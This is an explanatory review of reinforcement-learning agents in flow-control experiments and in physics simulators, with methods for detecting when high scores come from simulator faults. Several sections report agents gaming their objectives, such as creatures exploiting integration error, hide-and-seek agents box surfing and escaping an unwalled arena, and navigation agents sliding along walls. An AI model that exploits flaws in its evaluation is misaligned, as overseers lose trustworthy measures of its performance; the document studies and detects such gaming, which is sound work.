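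The agent used DreamerV3, a general-purpose algorithm that learns a predictive model of its environment, with its default settings. The reward was the decrease in measured drag since the start of the episode or, in a separate task, the increase. Each training run had sixty one-minute episodes, with a minute between them for the water to settle. Terpin and D'Andrea trained ten agents for each combination of task and observations. Some agents received the velocity map, while the others received only the drag and the commanded and actual rotation rates.

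In a search for good sinusoidal motions, run for comparison, turning the cylinder back and forth three times a second at full amplitude cut drag by about 32%, and doing so 0.776 times a second raised it by about 28%. Agents given the velocity map found strong policies for both minimising and maximising drag within minutes. Agents without it learned to minimise drag more slowly and less reliably, and they consistently failed to maximise it.

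The motor sits on the same shaft as the torque sensor that measures drag, so its spinning could have produced a false drag reduction. To check this, Terpin and D'Andrea ran their sinusoidal motions in still water, where the readings stayed between −0.48 and 0.56 millinewton-metres. The uncontrolled reading in the stream was 82.6 millinewton-metres, so a 32% reduction is about 26 millinewton-metres, nearly fifty times the largest still-water reading. They accounted for drift by measuring each change from the start of its episode, and they drew no conclusions from differences of a few percent.

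The reward charges nothing for motor power. This isn't exploitation, because drag itself was the objective, but the result doesn't show an energy saving. A rough estimate suggests how close the balance might be. Friction on a flat surface that oscillates in its own plane takes an average power per unit area of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}U_0^2\sqrt{\rho\mu\omega/2},$$

where $U_0$ is the peak surface speed and $\omega$ the angular frequency. For the sinusoid that minimises drag, this comes to about 0.022 watts per metre of cylinder. The 32% drag reduction saves about 0.012 watts per metre multiplied by the uncontrolled drag coefficient, so the coefficient would have to exceed 1.9 for the motion to pay for itself. A cylinder in an open stream has a coefficient of about 1 at this Reynolds number. This cylinder blocks 42% of the channel's width, which raises the coefficient by an unknown amount. The balance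 could therefore go either way, even before the motor's own losses.

### What open-loop replay tests

Terpin and D'Andrea recorded action sequences throughout training from agents that received the velocity map, then replayed each sequence five times without feedback. The replays matched live performance within the experimental scatter in drag minimisation, but fell slightly but consistently short of it in drag maximisation.

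Because the wake is chaotic, every replay starts from a different flow, with vortices in different places. A policy that timed its actions to individual vortices would therefore lose its effect when replayed. These policies kept nearly all of their effect, so they work mainly as fixed rhythms, with feedback adding a small correction in drag maximisation. Replaying the same actions five times also guards against luck, because a favourable stretch of flow could produce one high score but is unlikely to occur in all five replays.

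Replay can't detect a false sensor signal, because the signal would recur in every replay. The still-water test was therefore necessary even though the replays succeeded.

If a policy's recorded actions reduce drag equally well when replayed without feedback, the policy is not exploiting its reward, because the objective of lower drag did not require it to respond to the wake. The result would undermine only a claim about how the policy works, such as that it reduces drag by reacting to the turbulence.

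### Early measurements that point the wrong way

The two tasks use the same cylinder and their rewards differ only in sign, but agents without the velocity map failed only at maximizing drag. Terpin and D'Andrea trace this to the start of the episode, when actions that substantially raise drag in the long run lower it at first. A sudden rotation helps the flow stay attached on one side of the cylinder and makes it separate earlier on the other, which initially produces a net reduction in drag.

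Control engineers call a system non-minimum-phase if it first responds in the opposite direction to its eventual change, as drag does here. A bicycle is a familiar example, because a rider turning right first steers briefly to the left. A good drag-maximising strategy lowers the reward at first, so an agent that observes only drag and rotation has little reason to continue it. The velocity map helps, presumably because the wake shows signs of the later increase before the drag does.

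Terpin and D'Andrea ruled out several other explanations. Agents still failed when they also received a clock signal or used a smaller network. Other standard algorithms failed too, even when the best of them trained for ten hours. A good strategy existed, since a plain sinusoid raised drag by 28%. But none of these tests isolates the early dip as the cause. A more direct test would withhold the reward for the first few seconds of each episode. If agents then learned to maximise drag without the map, the explanation would be much stronger.

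These agents failed to learn and did not exploit anything. Scoring policies over only the first few seconds would, because of the dip, rank the best drag-maximising policy below a motionless cylinder. This evaluation error would be more extreme than those from short scoring windows in simulated channels.

### Control cylinders and calculated friction

*Deep reinforcement learning for separation control in turbulent wind-tunnel flow* (2026) notes that the energy used by active flow control often outweighs the benefits, which is why it matters to include power use in the reward. Fan and colleagues compared rewards with and without power use. Their main cylinder was 5.08 cm across, with two small rotating cylinders just behind it, each an eighth of its diameter. A carriage towed all three at 0.2 m/s, giving a Reynolds number of 10,160. The agent read the total drag and lift ten times a second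 and set the two rotation speeds.

In the preprint *Reinforcement Learning for Active Flow Control in Experiments*, Fan and colleagues gave an agent a reward based on drag, with a small lift penalty. The agent took about ten runs to learn to spin the small cylinders in opposite directions at nearly full speed. This cut the drag coefficient by about 38%, from 1.171 with the small cylinders still to about 0.72, which was also the lowest value in 169 constant-speed tests. The same reward failed when they removed a filter that suppressed noise in the force readings.

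Without the lift penalty, training plateaued between runs 55 and 150, with a drag coefficient near 0.83 and a lift coefficient as high as 0.77. At around run 155, drag suddenly dropped to 0.72 and lift nearly vanished. The lopsided wake had more drag than the symmetric one, the opposite of what Rabault and colleagues found in their simulation. The agent was therefore stuck at a poor solution and was not exploiting the missing penalty. Anyone who stopped after 100 runs might have mistaken the plateau for convergence.

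For the next task, Fan and colleagues subtracted the power needed to overcome friction on the small cylinders:

$$r = (C_{D,0}-C_D) - C_f\frac{\pi d}{D}\left(|\epsilon_1|^3+|\epsilon_2|^3\right).$$

Here $d/D$ is the ratio of the diameters, $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ are the surface speeds of the small cylinders relative to the towing speed, and $C_f = 0.0097$ is a friction coefficient. At full speed ($\epsilon = 3.66$), the drag term is about 0.45 and the friction term is about 0.37, so the net saving is 0.08, or about 7% of the original towing power. A 38% drag reduction therefore greatly overstates the success of spinning at full speed.

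The best constant speed under this reward was about 80% of the maximum, which nearly halves the friction penalty. The agent learned to operate near that speed. Its best runs scored higher than any constant speed, and Fan and colleagues suggest this could be because it varied the rotation. But they compared single runs with an average over three experiments, so some of the advantage may be luck.

Fan and colleagues took the friction coefficient from a standard formula and did not measure the motors' power. The reward also omits losses in the motors and bearings. If spinning took just 21% more power in total than the formula predicts, spinning at full speed would save nothing.

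### Jets on a model truck

*Deep reinforcement learning for active control of a three-dimensional bluff body wake* (Amico, Cafiero and Iuso, 2022) describes agents trained at the Politecnico di Torino on a one-tenth-scale model of a square-backed truck in a 9.1 m/s wind. Air jets pulsed through narrow slots along the top, bottom and side edges of the rear face. The agent chose a strength and frequency for the jets, and each choice stayed fixed during a 20-second measurement. One reward was the fall in drag coefficient, and the other added a term that decreased as the average voltage on the air valves rose.

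| Reward | Sensors on the rear face | Drag reduction (%) | Drag saved per unit of jet momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drag only | pressure | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Drag only | pressure and microphones | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Drag and valve voltage | pressure | 3.0 | 9.7 |
| Drag and valve voltage | pressure and microphones | 4.1 | 8.9 |

These results come from tests after training. The abstract gives higher figures, 10% and 5%, which are closer to the best values during training.

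Amico and colleagues measure efficiency by the ratio in the last column and consider a controller energy-efficient if the ratio exceeds 1. The ratio is a poor guide to the total saving because a controller can score well by reducing drag only slightly, provided it uses very little energy. Dividing the drag reduction by the ratio gives the energy use in the same units as the drag reduction. With pressure sensors only, energy use is 1.2 points for the drag-only agent and 0.3 for the other, which leaves net savings of 7.3 and 2.7 points, so the agent trained on drag alone did better by the study's own measure of energy use.

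The order would reverse if the jets used more than about six times the power this measure implies. That is likely, because the laboratory supplied them from a compressed-air line rated for up to 10 bar, and compressing a kilogram of air to even twice atmospheric pressure takes at least 58,000 joules. If the air left the slots at about the wind speed, the drag-only agent would save only about 290 joules per kilogram of air. With the air supply included, both controllers therefore almost certainly used more power than they saved. A low-pressure fan would need much less power, and Amico and colleagues suggest that a real vehicle could use its exhaust gas.

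The second reward can also be lower for a strictly better controller. To keep the agent from improving one term at the expense of the other, Amico and colleagues doubled the reward when both terms were positive and differed by less than 0.005. If both terms equal 0.02, the doubled reward is 0.08. If the agent then raises the drag saving to 0.03 at the same voltage, it loses the bonus and earns at most 0.05. This flaw may help explain why these agents gave up so much drag reduction.

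### REACT and a metered power bill

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time reinforcement learning for turbulent state-dependent control in a bluff-body wake*, measured the actuators' electrical power directly. Their system, REACT, controls two motorised flaps at the rear side edges of an Ahmed body, a simplified car shape. The model is 0.6 m long. The agent reads 64 pressure sensors on the rear face and moves the flaps 100 times a second. Its reward is the net power saving,

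$$r = (F_0 - F)\,U - P_{\text{flap}},$$

where $F_0$ is the average drag force before control, $F$ is the current drag force and $U$ is the wind speed. The last term comes from the voltage and current supplied to the flap motors, so it includes their electrical and mechanical losses.

After 300 episodes of 40 seconds each, the agent reduced drag by 3.64% in a 15 m/s wind. Zhang and colleagues compare the agent with three controllers that other researchers had designed from wake models and tested on the same set-up.

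| Controller | Drag reduction (%) | Share of saved power used by flaps (%) | Net energy saved in ten minutes (J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| REACT | 3.64 | 15.8 | 372 |
| Loop-shaped | 2.00 | 24.0 | 185 |
| Filtered | 1.60 | 15.0 | 165 |
| Proportional | 0.90 | 11.0 | 108 |

REACT's lower drag saves about 0.74 watts, of which the flaps use 0.12. The remaining 0.62 watts is about 3.1% of the power needed to overcome drag. This is a small but genuine success, and REACT accounts for actuator power more strictly than the other experiments do. It still leaves out the pressure scanner and the computer that runs the policy, which must use far more than 0.62 watts in the laboratory. That overhead would matter less on a full-size vehicle, where the same percentage saves much more power.

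The size of the drag reduction also depends on the baseline. Fitting the flaps and holding them still reduced drag by 6.67% without using any power. Zhang and colleagues add the two reductions to get 10.31%, but the active control acts on drag that the flaps have already lowered, so the combined reduction is about 10.1%. Roughly two-thirds of that comes from the shape of the flaps.

The active reduction is only about 0.05 newtons, roughly the weight of a five-gram object, so sensor drift could affect the result. Zhang and colleagues averaged three tests, each with ten minutes of uncontrolled flow followed by ten minutes of control. The standard deviation was 0.09 percentage points, but a steady drift would bias all three tests in the same direction because the order never changed. The pressure sensors provide a separate check, and their readings agree reasonably well with the force measurements.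 Average pressure on the rear face recovered by 7.2%. Multiplied by the area of that face, this recovery accounts for about 70% of the fall in drag. The same calculation accounts for about 80% of the reduction from the stationary flaps.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a single policy on data from winds of 15 and 17 m/s, and it reduced drag at speeds from 6 to 36 m/s. They report drag and pressure across this range but give the net energy only at 15 m/s. The power lost to drag grows with the cube of the speed, so at 6 m/s a 3.64% reduction would save only about 0.05 watts. The controller would lower drag at 6 m/s but use more energy than it saves, unless the flaps use at least 60% less power than at 15 m/s.

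When Zhang and colleagues replayed a recorded sequence of flap movements open-loop from a different starting flow, the drag reduction and energy saving disappeared, the opposite of the result in the water channel. The uncontrolled wake leans to one side and switches irregularly to the other every five to ten seconds. The flaps work by opposing the lean, so a recorded movement often comes at the wrong time. The failed replay is good evidence that REACT relies on feedback, while the evidence that it saves energy comes from the power meter. A standard algorithm trained on the same body held both flaps at nearly constant angles and still achieved a real drag reduction, though a smaller one than REACT's.

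## Agents that exploit errors in the physics simulator

A physics simulator only approximates the laws of physics. Where the approximation is wrong, a policy can earn a high score for a motion that no real body could make, even if the reward measures exactly what the designers want, such as distance travelled.

### How a simulator creates impossible motion

The physics engine, the part of a simulator that calculates forces and moves bodies, advances time in small steps. The simplest rule for doing so, Euler's method, treats velocity and force as constant during each step. For a mass $m$ on a spring of stiffness $k$, with $\omega^2 = k/m$ and time step $h$, it gives

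$$x_{n+1} = x_n + h\,v_n, \qquad v_{n+1} = v_n - h\,\omega^2 x_n.$$

Substituting these into the energy $E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}kx^2$ gives

$$E_{n+1} = (1 + h^2\omega^2)\,E_n,$$

so the energy grows at every step although nothing is driving the spring.

An undamped 1 kg mass on a 100 N/m spring, pulled out by 0.1 m and released, starts with 0.5 joules of energy, which should stay constant. With explicit Euler integration and a time step of 0.02 seconds, the energy rises by 4% per step, even though each oscillation is divided into about 31 steps.

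| Time step (s) | Steps in one second | Energy after one second (J) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50 | 3.55 |
| 0.002 | 500 | 0.61 |
| 0.0002 | 5,000 | 0.51 |

For small steps, the energy grows at a rate of about $h\omega^2$ per second. Doubling the frequency quadruples this rate, so rapid shaking gains the most energy. Many engines remove the drift with a small change to the method. They update the velocity first and use the new value to move the mass. In this example, the energy then only swings between about 0.45 and 0.56 joules.

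Contact is a second source of false energy. Suppose a 1 kg foot comes down at 1 m/s and the time step is 0.01 seconds. The foot can sink 1 cm into the floor before the simulator detects the contact. If the floor acts as a spring with a stiffness of 40,000 N/m, it pushes back with 400 N for the whole next step, which changes the foot's velocity by 4 m/s. The foot leaves at 3 m/s, with nine times its original kinetic energy. With a time step of 0.001 seconds, its speed on leaving would be within 1% of its original speed.

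Physics engines differ in how they separate overlapping bodies. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026), an audit of robot benchmarks, reports that MuJoCo removes an overlap gradually over several steps, while NVIDIA's PhysX pushes the bodies apart within a single step, up to a maximum speed that the user can set.

Some faults come from missing rules. An arena without walls lets an agent leave, and a navigation simulator may let a robot slide along a wall that would stop a real robot.

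### Creatures that gained free energy

The best-known early cases come from Karl Sims, who in 1994 evolved both the bodies and the control networks of virtual creatures made of connected blocks. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) describe how some of these creatures exploited errors in the physics simulator.

When Sims selected for swimming, some creatures reached unrealistic speeds by twitching small body parts very quickly. The simulator used Euler's method, which was adequate for ordinary motion but accumulated errors when parts moved fast. When Sims selected for jumping, creatures knocked two of their own corners together in a way that triggered a fault in the collision code and threw them into the air. After Sims repaired both faults, the search found movements that obeyed physics. The published system used a more accurate method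 that adapts its time step to the estimated error, and also shortened a step whenever two parts would otherwise overlap too far.

Lehman and colleagues describe how soft robots later evolved by Cheney and colleagues could alter the simulator's time step. To save computation, the simulator used longer steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, which made the steps so long that the lowest cells sank into the ground undetected. The engine then pushed these cells out, and the energy from the pushes made the robots vibrate across the floor. To prevent this, the researchers increased the damping at the ground, raised the minimum body size and changed the formula for the time step.

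Fixing one simulator error may just expose another. In another of these anecdotes, a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms placed every atom at the same point. After the physicists patched their model to forbid this, the next search violated a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

### Hide-and-seek without walls or footing

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo. Hiders earned +1 at each step when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker saw any of them, and seekers earned the opposite. The agents could move boxes and ramps and lock them in place. For the first 40% of each 240-step episode, the seekers could not move and neither team received any reward.

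Early versions of the hide-and-seek environment had no outer boundary. Dharna and colleagues recount that hiders used their head start to grab a wall and run backwards indefinitely, holding it between themselves and the seekers. The fault was easy to notice because the hiders always won. The researchers added walls and a 10-point penalty for going too far outside an 18-metre square. The penalty presumably applies at every step, since a single deduction would hardly matter to a hider that can earn up to 144 points in an episode. After these changes, the teams developed the strategies the researchers had hoped for. Hiders built forts, seekers used ramps to climb in, and hiders learned to lock the ramps away.

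After 380 million episodes, seekers also learned to "surf" by climbing a locked ramp onto a box, gripping the box, and riding it to the fort. A real rider would have nothing to push against, but a seeker could move itself and the box because the simulator let agents apply a force to themselves whether or not they were touching the ground.

Box surfing appears in Baker and colleagues' statistics only as a slight rise in box movement. Reward is no clearer a sign. OpenAI, where the team worked, notes that reward in a contest between agents can't be used to tell whether both sides are steadily improving or stagnating. The researchers left the fault in place, and hiders responded to the surfing by locking every box before they built a fort. Small teams often ran out of time to do this, and the hiders' reward kept falling.

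Baker and colleagues count surfing and the defence against it among the six strategies that emerged, but they also list surfing among the inaccuracies in their environment that agents exploited. So only four of the six are good evidence of physically realistic tool use.

Hiders also found a fault in the contact calculation. They could force a ramp through the wall and out of the game by pushing it into a corner at the right angle.

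### An energy and momentum ledger for moving bodies

For a robot on fixed ground, the energy account takes the form of an inequality. Let $E$ be the robot's kinetic, gravitational and elastic energy, $\tau_j$ the torque of motor $j$, and $\dot q_j$ the speed of its joint. Then

$$E(T) - E(0) \le \sum_j \int_0^T \tau_j\,\dot q_j\,dt.$$

The right side is the work done by the motors. Friction and a motionless floor can only remove energy, so any gain beyond the motors' work must come from the simulator. The test is easy to apply because it doesn't require calculating the losses, but it can miss a small amount of false energy when friction losses are large. The bouncing foot fails the test because it gains 4 joules and has no motor.

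The momentum account is

$$M\frac{d\mathbf{V}}{dt} = \sum \mathbf{F}_{\text{ext}},$$

where $M$ is the total mass, $\mathbf{V}$ is the velocity of the centre of mass, and the sum covers external forces only, such as gravity, ground contact and water resistance. Joint motors push one part of the body against another and cannot change the total. Some of Sims's creatures moved by hitting themselves with their own paddles, thanks to a fault in how the simulated world conserved momentum, and this account would have exposed them.

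Box surfing shows that an energy and momentum check has to examine where each force comes from, as well as whether the totals balance. If the force the seeker applies to itself is counted as an ordinary external force, both totals balance. The violation appears only when someone checks what the seeker is pushing against.

A correct energy balance also doesn't prove that the score measures what the designers intended. Sims at first rewarded land creatures for average ground speed over ten seconds, and the search produced tall, rigid towers that fell over. The towers' energy came legitimately from their starting height. The reward was at fault, and Sims fixed it by letting each creature settle before scoring began. Incorrect friction can also pass an energy check, much as a wasteful wall controller can pass a momentum check with a residual of zero.

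Numerical drift limits how small a violation a conservation check can detect. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (2026) uses conserved quantities to find wrong parameters in simulators. In one test system, at the time step supplied with the benchmark, ordinary energy drift caused a larger violation than a 30% error in a parameter did. The paper suggests recomputing the motion with finer time steps or comparing only short stretches of it.

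### Rerunning the policy with a smaller time step

The time-step test keeps the trained policy fixed and shortens the simulator's time step. The interval between the policy's actions must stay the same, or the test also changes the control problem. For example, *∇Mimic* (Lu and Chen, 2026) trains a humanoid robot with a policy that acts every 20 milliseconds, while the engine takes four steps of 5 milliseconds per action. A test would run the same policy with eight steps of 2.5 milliseconds per action, then sixteen of 1.25.

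Testing at several step sizes is more informative than testing at two. As the steps shrink, a real result should approach a fixed value, while an advantage that comes from integration error should shrink too, as the surplus energy does in the spring table. In some engines the softness of contacts depends on the step size, so the tester also has to hold the contact settings fixed.

SimuGuard, the tool in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, applies the same idea to single episodes. It monitors every physics step, replays a recorded episode, and reruns it with one solver parameter changed. Because the replay is identical bit for bit, any difference in the rerun must come from that parameter.

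The audit found simulator errors that lowered the policy's score. Robots often put an object in the right place, but the physics engine then threw it out and the benchmark recorded a failure. A fixed threshold in PhysX's collision detection caused these ejections, which disappeared when the threshold was smaller. A policy can therefore score low in simulation even when it completes the task.

### Running the policy in a second engine

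Running a policy in a second engine with different equations might reveal a wrong contact model. A finer time step can't, because the engine will only solve the wrong equations more accurately. *PolySim* (Lei, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trained policies to make a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid imitate 14 human motions, then ran each policy unchanged in four simulators. An attempt counted as a failure if the average position error of the body ever exceeded half a metre.

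| Trained in | Success in IsaacGym | Success in IsaacSim | Success in Genesis | Success in MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IsaacGym | 100% | 32.1% | 22.9% | 50.0% |
| IsaacSim | 14.3% | 95.7% | 60.0% | 3.6% |
| Genesis | 4.3% | 72.1% | 100% | 12.1% |

In tests by Lei and colleagues, every policy succeeded at least 95% of the time in its own simulator, and none exceeded 73% elsewhere. This drop doesn't show that the policies exploit impossible physics, because differences in how each simulator represents the robot, its motors and its contacts may matter as much as the choice of engine. For example, IsaacGym and IsaacSim both use NVIDIA's PhysX engine, yet the policy trained in IsaacGym did better in MuJoCo than in IsaacSim. Lei and colleagues tried to match the simulators' settings but could not remove every mismatch.

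A policy trained in three simulators at once succeeded about 56% of the time in MuJoCo, which was not one of the three. Its success rate was 53 percentage points higher than that of the policy trained in IsaacSim, the worst baseline, but only 6 points higher than that of the policy trained in IsaacGym.

Other transfers barely reduced success. *UniLab* (2026) exchanged policies between two engines, MuJoCoUni and MotrixSim, and ran 100 episodes for each combination. Success stayed at 100% for walking, a dance and a wall flip, and dropped noticeably only for a shuttle run. A perfect record over 100 episodes is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. *UniLab* also counts any episode that ends without early termination as a success, so a policy could move worse in the second engine and still score 100%.

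*GBC* (2025), another study of humanoid imitation, goes further and treats a successful run in MuJoCo as confirmation that its policy is not overfitted to IsaacSim. That conclusion is too strong, because although the run is good evidence that the policy does not rely on faults specific to IsaacSim, it provides little evidence about faults that both simulators share.

### Adding noise to states and parameters

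Small random changes to starting positions, sensor readings, masses or friction can disrupt an exploit that needs precise timing, such as striking two corners together at a specific angle. Researchers can add this noise after training to test a policy, or during training to discourage fragile strategies.

Noise is much less effective against an error that is present throughout the simulator. If the stiffness of the spring in the first example varies by up to 20% in either direction, the spring's energy grows between about fivefold and tenfold in one second, instead of sevenfold. No stiffness in this range removes the false energy, because the integration method causes it.

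Similarly, in hide-and-seek, surfing emerged even though Baker and colleagues randomised the rooms, the number and shape of boxes, the team sizes and the starting positions. In some runs with less randomisation, agents stopped developing new strategies after the second, and hiders ran away behind boxes that they used as movable shields.

Lei and colleagues tested parameter noise on one of their motions. Policies trained with noise in either IsaacGym or IsaacSim succeeded in MuJoCo only 10% of the time. Training across both simulators also gave 10%, but adding Genesis as a third, without noise, gave 100%. One motion is too few to rank parameter noise against multi-simulator training in general.

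### Keeping a tokamak controller away from known errors

When designers know where a simulator is wrong, they can train the policy to avoid that region. Degrave, Felici and colleagues did this in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022) for a tokamak, a ring-shaped device that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. Their policy read magnetic sensors and set the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second.

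The simulator was generally accurate, but Degrave and colleagues knew of regions where it represented the plasma poorly, so they used what they call "learned-region avoidance". If the simulated plasma met a termination condition, the episode stopped and the policy received a large negative reward. In slides on the project, Felici (2022) gives three examples of these conditions: coil currents beyond their limits, plasma too far from its target, and a failure of the simulator's solver to converge. Penalizing solver failures removes any incentive to seek states for which the simulator has no valid solution.

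The same method also addressed a hardware fault. The real power supplies could stick at zero current when the current reversed and the requested voltage was too low. A reward term that penalized currents near zero led the policy to raise the voltage when the current crossed zero, which avoided the problem. Training also included sensor noise, delays, and random variation in plasma pressure and resistance within ranges taken from earlier experiments. The policy could not observe the sampled values, so it had to work across the whole range.

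The policies then ran on the real tokamak without further adjustment. In the first demonstration, the typical error was 0.62 kiloamperes in plasma current and 0.75 cm in shape, within the targets of 5 kiloamperes and 2 cm. This is strong evidence that the policies did not depend on simulator errors. It can't show how much region avoidance contributed, because the successful policies were also trained with the realistic sensors and the parameter variation.

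Avoidance works only for known errors, and it may exclude good strategies that pass through the forbidden region. It also doesn't guarantee that a controller will work on hardware. Degrave and colleagues recommend a separate protection system for any tokamak that can't tolerate a sudden loss of control over the plasma.

### Shared errors and delicate strategies

Two simulators can agree because they contain the same mistake. Lu and Chen train their humanoid in NablaEngine, a new simulator, and score it in another, MuJoCo Warp, where it reaches 0.929 on a normalised scale. NablaEngine was built to compute MuJoCo's contact dynamics, so the agreement is good evidence that the new code is correct but hardly tests whether MuJoCo's soft contacts resemble real ones. A policy trained by the same method also ran unchanged on a physical G1 robot, which better tests the contacts, at least for the motions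 it performed.

Agents trained across several engines can still exploit errors that all the engines share. Lei and colleagues prove that a mixture of simulators can have a smaller gap to reality than any single one, but the proof assumes that reality lies closer to some mixture than to each simulator alone. If every engine makes floors too slippery, for instance, any mixture of them will too.

Comparison with something outside the simulator is even more necessary when the simulator is learned, meaning that a neural network predicts the next state. A learned simulator has no equations to solve at a finer resolution, and an agent can steer it into states unlike its training data. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment by Ha and Schmidhuber in which an agent trained inside a learned version of the video game Doom moved in ways that stopped monsters' fireballs from ever forming. The strategy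 would fail in the real game, where such movements don't have this effect.

A policy can also fail the check without having exploited a simulator error. Contact makes motion extremely sensitive to small differences, so a policy that has learned a real but precise movement may fall when the time step changes. Lu and Chen found that when the simulated G1's feet were crossed, a single control step could amplify gradients, which measure how strongly a tiny change affects the outcome, up to 360 million times. The comparison should use success rates over many starting states because individual trajectories will diverge even if both simulations are sound.

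The energy ledger helps distinguish a delicate movement from one that exploits integration error, because the energy totals balance only for the delicate movement. If the ledger is inconclusive, researchers can continue training the policy at the finer time step. A policy that has learned a real skill should regain most of its score. If repeated attempts fail, the original score probably depended on the coarse time step, though these failures cannot prove that no policy would succeed at the finer one.

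## Wall sliding in navigation: does the simulated score predict the real one?

Two simulators can contain the same error, so the most direct check on a simulated score is to run the same policy on a real robot. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) did this with nine navigation policies to find out whether those that did best in simulation also did best in reality. The policies were trained in Habitat, a simulator that moves a virtual robot through 3D scans of real buildings.

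### One room, scanned and real

The agent starts in a room it has never seen. It receives camera images and the direction and distance to a goal, and it can turn 30° left or right, move 25 cm forward, or stop. An episode succeeds if the agent stops within 20 cm of the goal in at most 200 steps. Besides the success rate, Kadian and colleagues report success weighted by path length (SPL), which gives less credit for detours:

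$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,\frac{\ell_i}{\max(p_i,\ell_i)},$$

where $S_i$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, $\ell_i$ is the length of the shortest route and $p_i$ is the length of the route taken.

The test room measured 6.5 by 10 metres, with cardboard boxes as obstacles in three layouts. The researchers scanned each layout and loaded the scan into Habitat. The nine agents differed in their sensors and in the simulator settings used for training. Each agent drove five routes per layout three times, giving 405 runs on LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot, and 405 matching runs in simulation.

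In Habitat, an agent that drove into a wall at an angle slid along it. Many game engines allow this sliding because it makes control smoother for human players, but the real robot has bump sensors that stop it on contact. Some agents learned to shorten their paths by driving into an obstacle and sliding around it. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line between its two end points, so a slide around a corner was measured as if the agent had gone through the obstacle.

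### The correlation before and after

Kadian and colleagues summarise the comparison in one number, the sim-versus-real correlation coefficient (SRCC). If policy $i$ scores $s_i$ in simulation and $r_i$ in reality, it is the ordinary Pearson correlation across the $n$ policies:

$$\text{SRCC} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-\bar s)(r_i-\bar r)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-\bar s)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i-\bar r)^2}}.$$

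A value near 1 means a better simulated score tends to go with a better real one, while a value near 0 means the simulated score doesn't predict the real one.

| | Sliding on | Sliding off |
|---|---|---|
| SRCC for success rate | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| SRCC for SPL | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of agents ranked differently by SPL, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |
| Average simulated SPL (real average 0.57) | 0.67 | 0.52 |

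Kadian and colleagues searched 22 simulator settings, with sliding on or off and eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best setting and the original one both had no movement error, so the whole improvement came from turning sliding off. They suspect that their model of movement error didn't match the robot.

The correlation for success was so low partly because all but one of the agents succeeded nearly every time in simulation, while their real success rates varied widely.

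Nine agents are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. By the standard approximation, the 95% interval is about −0.55 to 0.75 for the correlation of 0.18, and about 0.41 to 0.97 for the correlation of 0.844. A single agent can also change the result considerably. In the published SPL scores, an agent that estimated depth from colour images had the lowest simulated score, 0.37, but a middling real score of 0.53. Without it, the SPL correlation would be 0.79 with sliding on and 0.91 with sliding off, a much smaller improvement.

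An agent that bumps into walls benefits from sliding even if it has not learned to exploit it. When sliding was turned off, simulated SPL fell by an average of 0.20 for the three of the nine agents that had trained with it, and by 0.13 for the six that had trained without it.

The three agents trained with sliding averaged 0.61 in the real room, against 0.55 for the others. These averages don't support Kadian and colleagues' claim that sliding policies "fail disastrously in the real world", though the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sliding, because those three agents also trained without movement error. Sliding around a corner exploits the simulator, but these agents could also reach goals without it, so their simulated average of 0.77 is best described as overstated success.

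### Four policies with excellent scores

Consider four invented policies, where A slides around corners most often and D never touches a wall.

| Policy | Simulated success | Real success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 30% |
| B | 97% | 45% |
| C | 96% | 60% |
| D | 95% | 75% |

The correlation is exactly −1. Someone who saw only A's simulated score of 98% would have no reason to doubt it. Testing A on a robot would reveal the 68-point drop, but finding out that the simulator ranks the worst policy first requires comparing how several policies rank in simulation and on the robot.

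The correlation does not account for how small the simulated differences are. Confirming that one policy leads another by one point takes a few thousand simulated episodes per policy. With only 45 episodes each, the ranking in simulation would be mostly luck, and the correlation could take almost any value.

The correlation also fails to reveal an exploit that all the policies share. Suppose sliding adds 50 points to every policy, so that the simulated scores are 95, 85, 75 and 65 and the real ones are 45, 35, 25 and 15. The correlation is now +1, since adding the same amount to every score doesn't change it. The simulated scores identify the best policy, but each is more than twice the real score. Evaluations therefore need to report the average difference between simulated and real scores, here 50 points, alongside the correlation.

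Recent studies often also report the mean maximum rank violation. *SimFoundry* (2026) explains that this measure takes, for each policy, the largest difference in real score between that policy and any other that the simulator ranks in the wrong order, then averages these differences across policies. It is 37.5 points in the first example but zero in the second, where it also fails to detect the shared exploit.

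### Simulation optimisation bias

Kadian and colleagues knew which rule of their simulator was wrong. More often, designers know only that a mass or friction coefficient lies in some range, and they train the policy on simulators sampled from that range. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019) show in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* that the policy's score on those simulators is too high on average, even when the range is right.

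Let $\xi$ be the uncertain parameters and $J(\theta,\xi)$ the return of policy $\theta$ in a simulator with those parameters. Let $\hat J_n(\theta)$ be the policy's average return over $n$ sampled simulators. The simulation optimisation bias is

$$b = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[\max_{\theta}\hat J_n(\theta)\right] - \max_{\theta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[J(\theta,\xi)\right] \ge 0.$$

The first term is the score of a policy tuned to the sample, averaged over possible samples. The second is the best score any single policy can achieve over the whole range. The bias can't be negative, because on each sample the tuned policy does at least as well as the policy that is best overall.

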